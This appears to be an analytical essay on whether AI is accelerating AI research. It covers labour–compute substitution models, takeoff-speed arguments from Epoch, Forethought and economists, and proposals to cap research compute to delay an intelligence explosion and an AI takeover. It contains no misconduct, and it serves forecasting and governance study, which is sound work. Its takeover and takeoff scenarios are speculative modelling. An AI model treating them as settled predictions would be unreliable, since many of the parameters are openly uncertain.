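A model's capabilities depend on better methods and on more training compute. If overall progress became twice as fast while training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods must have improved more than twice as fast. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.

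Cotra then gives labour and experiment compute equal exponents and assumes that compute stayed on its old trend. Under these assumptions, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra therefore settles on about 10 times as much, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

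Tadepalli assumes that compute kept up with labour. If it had, the speed-up would have needed much less help from AI. With Tadepalli's exponents, making methods arrive 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times the labour if compute stays on trend, but only 2.5 times if compute grows in proportion to labour.

The staff's figure of 12 fits poorly with Tadepalli's account. Multiplying both labour and compute by 12 would make progress 12 times as fast, far beyond anything METR measured. Even with compute on trend, the formula gives progress 3.9 times as fast, so either the shortage of easy ideas explains the remaining gap or the staff are overestimating. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's Mythos model had made employees even four times as fast. The self-reports are therefore only weak evidence that compute lagged behind.

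### Does compute bought because of AI count as AI's contribution?

Tadepalli suggests a charitable reading of METR's 80% figure, in which METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra R&D compute because that compute became worth buying only once AI had made researchers more productive.

It is reasonable to say that AI caused the whole acceleration. In the example where labour and compute both double, AI was necessary for the whole gain, because a company that lost its AI would also stop paying for the extra chips, and its progress would fall back to the old pace.

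The answer changes if the question is what would happen if compute were limited. If AI were still available but compute stayed on its old trend, progress would be 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, so the limit would remove 54 of the 100 percentage points gained. Both answers can be right, because most of the gain needed both inputs. Forecasters should count compute separately, because software can be copied at almost no cost, while each further round of Tadepalli's acceleration requires buying more chips.

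Tadepalli concludes from this that rules restricting R&D compute would slow AI development more than METR's 80% implies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed caps on both R&D and training compute. The case for these caps does not depend on how much compute Anthropic has added so far. If the company relied mostly on AI this year, a cap set at its current trend would have removed little of the gain, but it could matter more later, when the company wanted to catch up.

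The choice of accounting also affects how Anthropic's safety policy applies. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks METR's findings already meet both conditions.

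Under Tadepalli's split, though, AI's 44% of a doubling is a speed-up of only 1.36 times (2^0.44). If a strict reading counted all extra experiment compute under "other inputs", a company could remain below the threshold while its models improved at twice the old pace. Buying more chips could even help the company stay below the threshold, because it would lower the share of the speed-up attributed to AI.

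Anthropic was already close to a twofold speed-up in the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but that METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. When estimates are this close to two, attributing even a small share of the speed-up to compute could change whether a company is above or below the threshold.

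## What does scarce experiment compute imply for the speed of takeoff?

A *takeoff* is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI does the research. Tadepalli and Cotra both used a formula in which enough research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. That assumption matters little when the pace of progress doubles, but a great deal when AI supplies hundreds of times as much labour as people do and the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

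### How well labour can replace compute

Economists have a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour from people and AI, all measured relative to today. The weight α sets how much compute counts at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. ρ is easier to interpret through the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%.

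When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Tadepalli used. When σ is 1 or more, adding labour can raise the pace without limit even if compute is fixed. When σ is below 1, the pace cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) × K, however much labour the laboratory adds.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (α = 0.5), compute stays at 1 and labour rises 900-fold, as in the scenario Forethought put to its five researchers, with 30 AI copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. If ρ is −0.4, the elasticity is about 0.7 and

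Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 900^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) ≈ 4.8

So 900 times the labour makes progress 4.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour would make it only 5.7 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in labour makes progress 30 times as fast (√900).

The example also overstates the effect of AI labour, because it assumes AI researchers use no chips. If running them took half the chips away from experiments, the 4.8 would fall to 2.5. Coding models and experiments may already compete for chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

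### What better triage adds

Better triage produces more useful results per GPU-hour, which has the same effect in the formula as more compute. If it doubles the useful results per GPU-hour, K becomes 2 and the pace rises from 4.8 to about 9.2. Doubling labour from 900 to 1,800 times today's level would raise the pace only from 4.8 to 5.0.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Pace if triage also doubles the yield | Gain from triage |
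|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 times |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 1.9 times |
| 0.83 | 10.2 | 32 | 17.6 | 1.7 times |
| 0.91 | 17.0 | 1,024 | 26.8 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 30 | None | 42.4 | 1.4 times |

When the yield of each GPU-hour rises by 1%, the pace rises by a percentage equal to compute's share of the sum inside the brackets:

αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

Compute's share is 0.5 at today's inputs and rises to 0.94 with 900 times the labour, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.71. As compute becomes scarcer relative to labour, a given percentage gain in experiment efficiency from triage comes closer to raising research output by the same percentage.

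Better selection of experiments could in principle make up for the entire compute shortage. Each GPU-hour would have to yield about 7.5 times as much as it does today for research with an elasticity of 0.71 to reach the 30-fold pace of the Cobb–Douglas case.

A better screen alone probably can't supply that much. In the worked example, 25% of the human ideas that passed the screen were real improvements. A perfect screen would raise that to 100%, so better screening could increase the hit rate at most fourfold. Foster and colleagues found that a real screen helped as much as having about 60% more chip time.

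A laboratory can also look for larger successes instead of more frequent ones. But if the gains from proposals follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. A thousand times as many proposals would therefore raise the best one's advantage by only about half, even if the screen identified it perfectly. The advantage grows faster if gains have fat tails, but nobody has shown that a screen can recognise the rare proposals that matter most in that case.

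AI's research judgement is still improving, which suggests that some of these gains are still to come. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions by human researchers and Claude models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

### One dataset with two answers

All of this depends on the elasticity, which hardly anyone has tried to measure for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Their method relies on the definition above. If a company minimises its costs, then

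ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of computation. The price of computation fell steeply relative to wages over the period, so σ can be read from how much more compute per person the companies bought in response.

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When Whitfill and Wu instead treated the scarce input as *near-frontier experiments*, meaning tests whose size grows with the company's largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all. In the 900-fold example, progress would be about 300 times as fast with an elasticity of 2.58 and no faster with an elasticity of zero.

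The two versions give different answers because one uses the price of raw computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but an experiment a tenth the size of the largest run costs ten times as much. By the first measure, companies that buy far more compute per researcher are switching to an input that has become cheap, while by the second they are paying rising prices for an input they can't do without.

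The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The assumption also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly.

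Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one way of adjusting the price of compute lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, the threshold for whether progress has a ceiling.

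### When progress feeds on itself

A faster pace is not necessarily an accelerating one. For that, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, although easy ideas run out along the way. Whitfill and Wu describe this with an equation for algorithmic quality, A:

speed at which A rises = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F is the formula for combining compute and labour. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve, λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and θ is a constant. When AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

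Whitfill and Wu ask when growth in A becomes explosive if the number of chips is fixed.

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

They find the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

Triage changes the condition when the elasticity is below 1. Suppose the yield of each GPU-hour grows as A^τ because better AI makes better choices. With plenty of labour, the condition becomes φ + τλ > 1. With invented values of 1 for λ and 0.3 for φ, τ has to exceed 0.7, so every doubling of algorithmic quality must raise the yield by more than 62%. A screen that starts with a 25% hit rate could sustain this for fewer than three doublings before its hit rate reached 100%, by which point algorithms would be about seven times as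 good. Triage could therefore support a burst of acceleration, but a longer one would need a longer-lasting way to reduce the compute each experiment uses.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, presents a more restrictive view. Its model treats experiment compute as the input to research, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete. If compute stopped growing, progress would keep slowing. The model excludes the disputed possibility that AI researchers could get more from the same chips.

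### Epoch's case that compute ends the acceleration

Writers at Epoch AI argue that compute is a bottleneck in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes at length. They argue that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that better planning can save only so much compute. As easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find, so progress on fixed compute must slow down once a laboratory has made its experiments as efficient as it can.

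Epoch said it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used 0.7 as an illustration, taken from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. It argued that at that value, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The obvious weakness is the comparison with factories. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, points out that the ratio of labour to machinery varies only about twofold across the places such studies cover, while a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input they have most of. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

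Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. That is more than the ceiling of 5.7 times as fast that unlimited labour could reach at an elasticity of 0.71.

But these guesses may not contradict a low elasticity. The best researchers are valuable partly because they choose better experiments, which raises K in the formula instead of L. A sceptic could accept the sixfold figure and still think that the number of experiments limits progress. The researchers Forethought interviewed also disagreed widely about how large this kind of gain could be. Epoch's argument works with any elasticity below 1, not just 0.7, because all of them give a ceiling. But at 0.91 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly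 matter for years of progress.

### Forethought's case that smaller experiments loosen the limit

Davidson's most important argument is that labs are limited by the number of experiments they can run, not by the number of chips they have. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to F then grow with A. Because doubling both inputs doubles F's output, the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1 for every elasticity, so the bottleneck no longer affects it.

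A sceptic would reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still run only the same number of tests at a tenth of the largest run's size. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Davidson also points out that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute.

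The historical point is strong evidence against an elasticity close to zero. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff in which the number of chips stays fixed, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in those years.

Whether small tests are enough is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Small models ranked training data fairly well, and Muon's advantage appeared in runs of a few GPU-hours. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past efficiency gains to changes whose benefits depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

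C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 10, increasing A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Increasing A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing, because the new algorithms need more compute than the laboratory has. Under these assumptions, even choosing perfectly which ideas to test would soon stop helping.

The same paper suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might turn to methods that work at small scale, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

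Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute holds research back only moderately until labour has grown many thousandfold. He gives a tentative 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise *effective training compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) 100,000-fold in under a year.

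One estimate puts recent progress in pretraining at threefold a year, a rate at which a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years. Achieving that gain in one year requires an average pace about 10.5 times today's, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. With an elasticity of 0.71, that pace is impossible unless triage or smaller tests at least double the yield of each GPU-hour. Another estimate has algorithms across all stages of training improving tenfold a year, in which case the required pace is only five times today's. The required speedup is therefore almost as uncertain as the strength of the bottleneck.

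### The nine economists' calculation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids choosing a formula for research and asks how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists published the first version in July 2026 and a revision in September. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. It occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

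- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable
- the amount by which capability rises when algorithms become more efficient

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency has added about 0.065 points. Each extra point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

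The actual figure seems lower than 15%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point, compounded.

A loop of this strength would still eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it. The product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so each gain in algorithms leads to a further gain about half as large, then a smaller one, and so on, which multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − 0.56). A doubling of the pace, like the one METR measured at Anthropic, could therefore happen without self-sustaining acceleration.

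The main objection is that the 9% averages over a period in which AI's usefulness rose quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The economists agree that the return has been rising. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and point out that labour is only one part of research effort. If labour accounted for half of that effort, a 9% gain in productivity would add about 4.5% to it.

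Scarce compute would also make the threshold harder to reach as AI labour became abundant. With an elasticity of 0.71 and equal starting weights, a 1% increase in labour raises research output by 0.5% today, but by only 0.06% once labour has grown 900-fold. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, AI would have to multiply effective labour by about 1.4 for each point today, and by about 12 after the 900-fold increase. An acceleration could therefore begin and then stop, which the economists call a growth spurt.

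Several other limits could slow AI's acceleration of research. AI might speed up one part of training until another part limits progress, or it might improve quickly at tasks with clear scores while learning little that helps with other tasks. In a note on METR's website, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for these limits is not overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They mean that the evidence is weak in both directions, and they are not forecasting such an acceleration.

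### Settling the question by experiment

Past data may never be enough to determine the elasticity, because companies expanded staff, chips and model sizes all at once. The nine economists suggest that a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. They expect this to be expensive, but using AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. Asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute or both would cost almost nothing.

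The managers' answers would have to be very precise. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour rises and compute stays fixed, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 30 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 5.5 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 11.7 |

Nobody could tell 1.38 from 1.41 by intuition, and it would be hard even with a careful trial. A 30-fold change makes the possibilities easy to tell apart. No company could give a team 30 times as many people, but it could easily give research agents 30 times as many thinking tokens while holding their GPU-hours constant.

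Such a trial should also test the winning methods on a much larger model. Otherwise it would only measure how well labour replaces compute in small experiments, where Davidson and the sceptics disagree least. Davidson's case would be much stronger if the methods found by agents with more time to think kept their advantage on the larger model, and Epoch's would be much stronger if that advantage vanished. But results for today's agents might not hold for later ones, since METR's tests suggest that weaker agents run out of ideas long before they run out of money.

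### Capping research compute

If experiments limit how fast AI can improve itself, a government or a group of companies could slow a takeoff by restricting the chips available for experiments. Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, propose doing this in two steps. Companies would first disclose how they divide their compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. They would then move compute from *capabilities research* to serving customers or safety research. Capabilities research here includes experiments, data preparation, training more capable models and running AI researchers that help with any of these.

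In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up a more durable agreement. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail.

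Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, the cap would slow the explosion by a factor of about 2.8. A one-year delay then implies an explosion that would take between six and seven months without the cap and about 19 months with it. The same cap would delay a two-year explosion by more than three and a half years.

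The effect of a compute cap also depends on the elasticity. In the example with 900 times the labour, cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 slows research about 4.1-fold if the elasticity is 0.71, but only 2.1-fold if it is 1. A cap would slow research most in Epoch's scenario, where compute was already limiting the acceleration.

Choosing experiments better would weaken the cap that scarce compute puts on takeoff speed, because a company could learn more from the same GPU-hours. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, doubling how much a company learns from each GPU-hour would make the intelligence explosion about 1.6 times as fast.

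| Triage | Explosion without the cap | Explosion with the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.6 months | 18.6 months | 12 months |
| Yield doubles with or without the cap | 4.1 months | 11.5 months | 7.4 months |
| Yield doubles only because of the cap | 6.6 months | 11.5 months | 4.9 months |

These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because triage helps with experiments but not with final training runs, and the cap covers both. Still, a company with fewer chips for research clearly has more reason to improve how it chooses experiments. In the worked example, cutting the budget from 10,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours, about as deep a cut as the cap would make, raised the shadow price of compute from $22 to $50.

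The proposal counts screening ideas as capabilities research, but this would hardly restrain companies, since Wang and colleagues' forecasts for 16 research proposals used only about a twentieth of the compute of one experiment. Companies with large private archives of past experiments would be best placed to get around a cap. A regulator could compensate by lowering the cap as screening improves, but would need to know how much companies learn per GPU-hour, which the disclosures would not show.

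Growth in the number of chips would also weaken the cap, because the cap limits research to a share of a company's compute rather than a fixed amount. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that grew at that rate would return to its old level of research compute after about 15 months, while still obeying the 15% limit. It would still have far less research compute than it would have had without the cap.

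Cheating is another concern. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could do research on chips they don't report, or label capabilities work as something else. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, two-fifths more than the limit.

Some rival proposals restrict AI labour instead of compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers carried on with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. If compute is the tighter constraint, slightly worse AI labour should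 make little difference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as such waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A wait would also limit one way around the cap, since a company could not use its newest model to choose experiments.

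A company may be able to improve safety by taking compute from its customers instead of cutting capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can take chips for safety work from either source. In a case where full-speed development had a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking chips from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance to 51%. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. These probabilities depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured, and the model limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed.

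A cap on research compute can also make progress faster once it ends. Forethought makes this objection to a related plan that would pause software progress while chips keep accumulating. If such a deal collapsed after compute had grown 100-fold, the intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast by the AI Futures Project's estimate. The effect would be smaller if Dean and Larsen's cap ended after a year. A company that raised the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 66% would immediately have 4.4 times as much research compute. If its chips had grown 3.3-fold during the year, it would have about 14.5 times as much as when the cap began. It would also keep whatever it had learned about choosing experiments while research compute was scarce.
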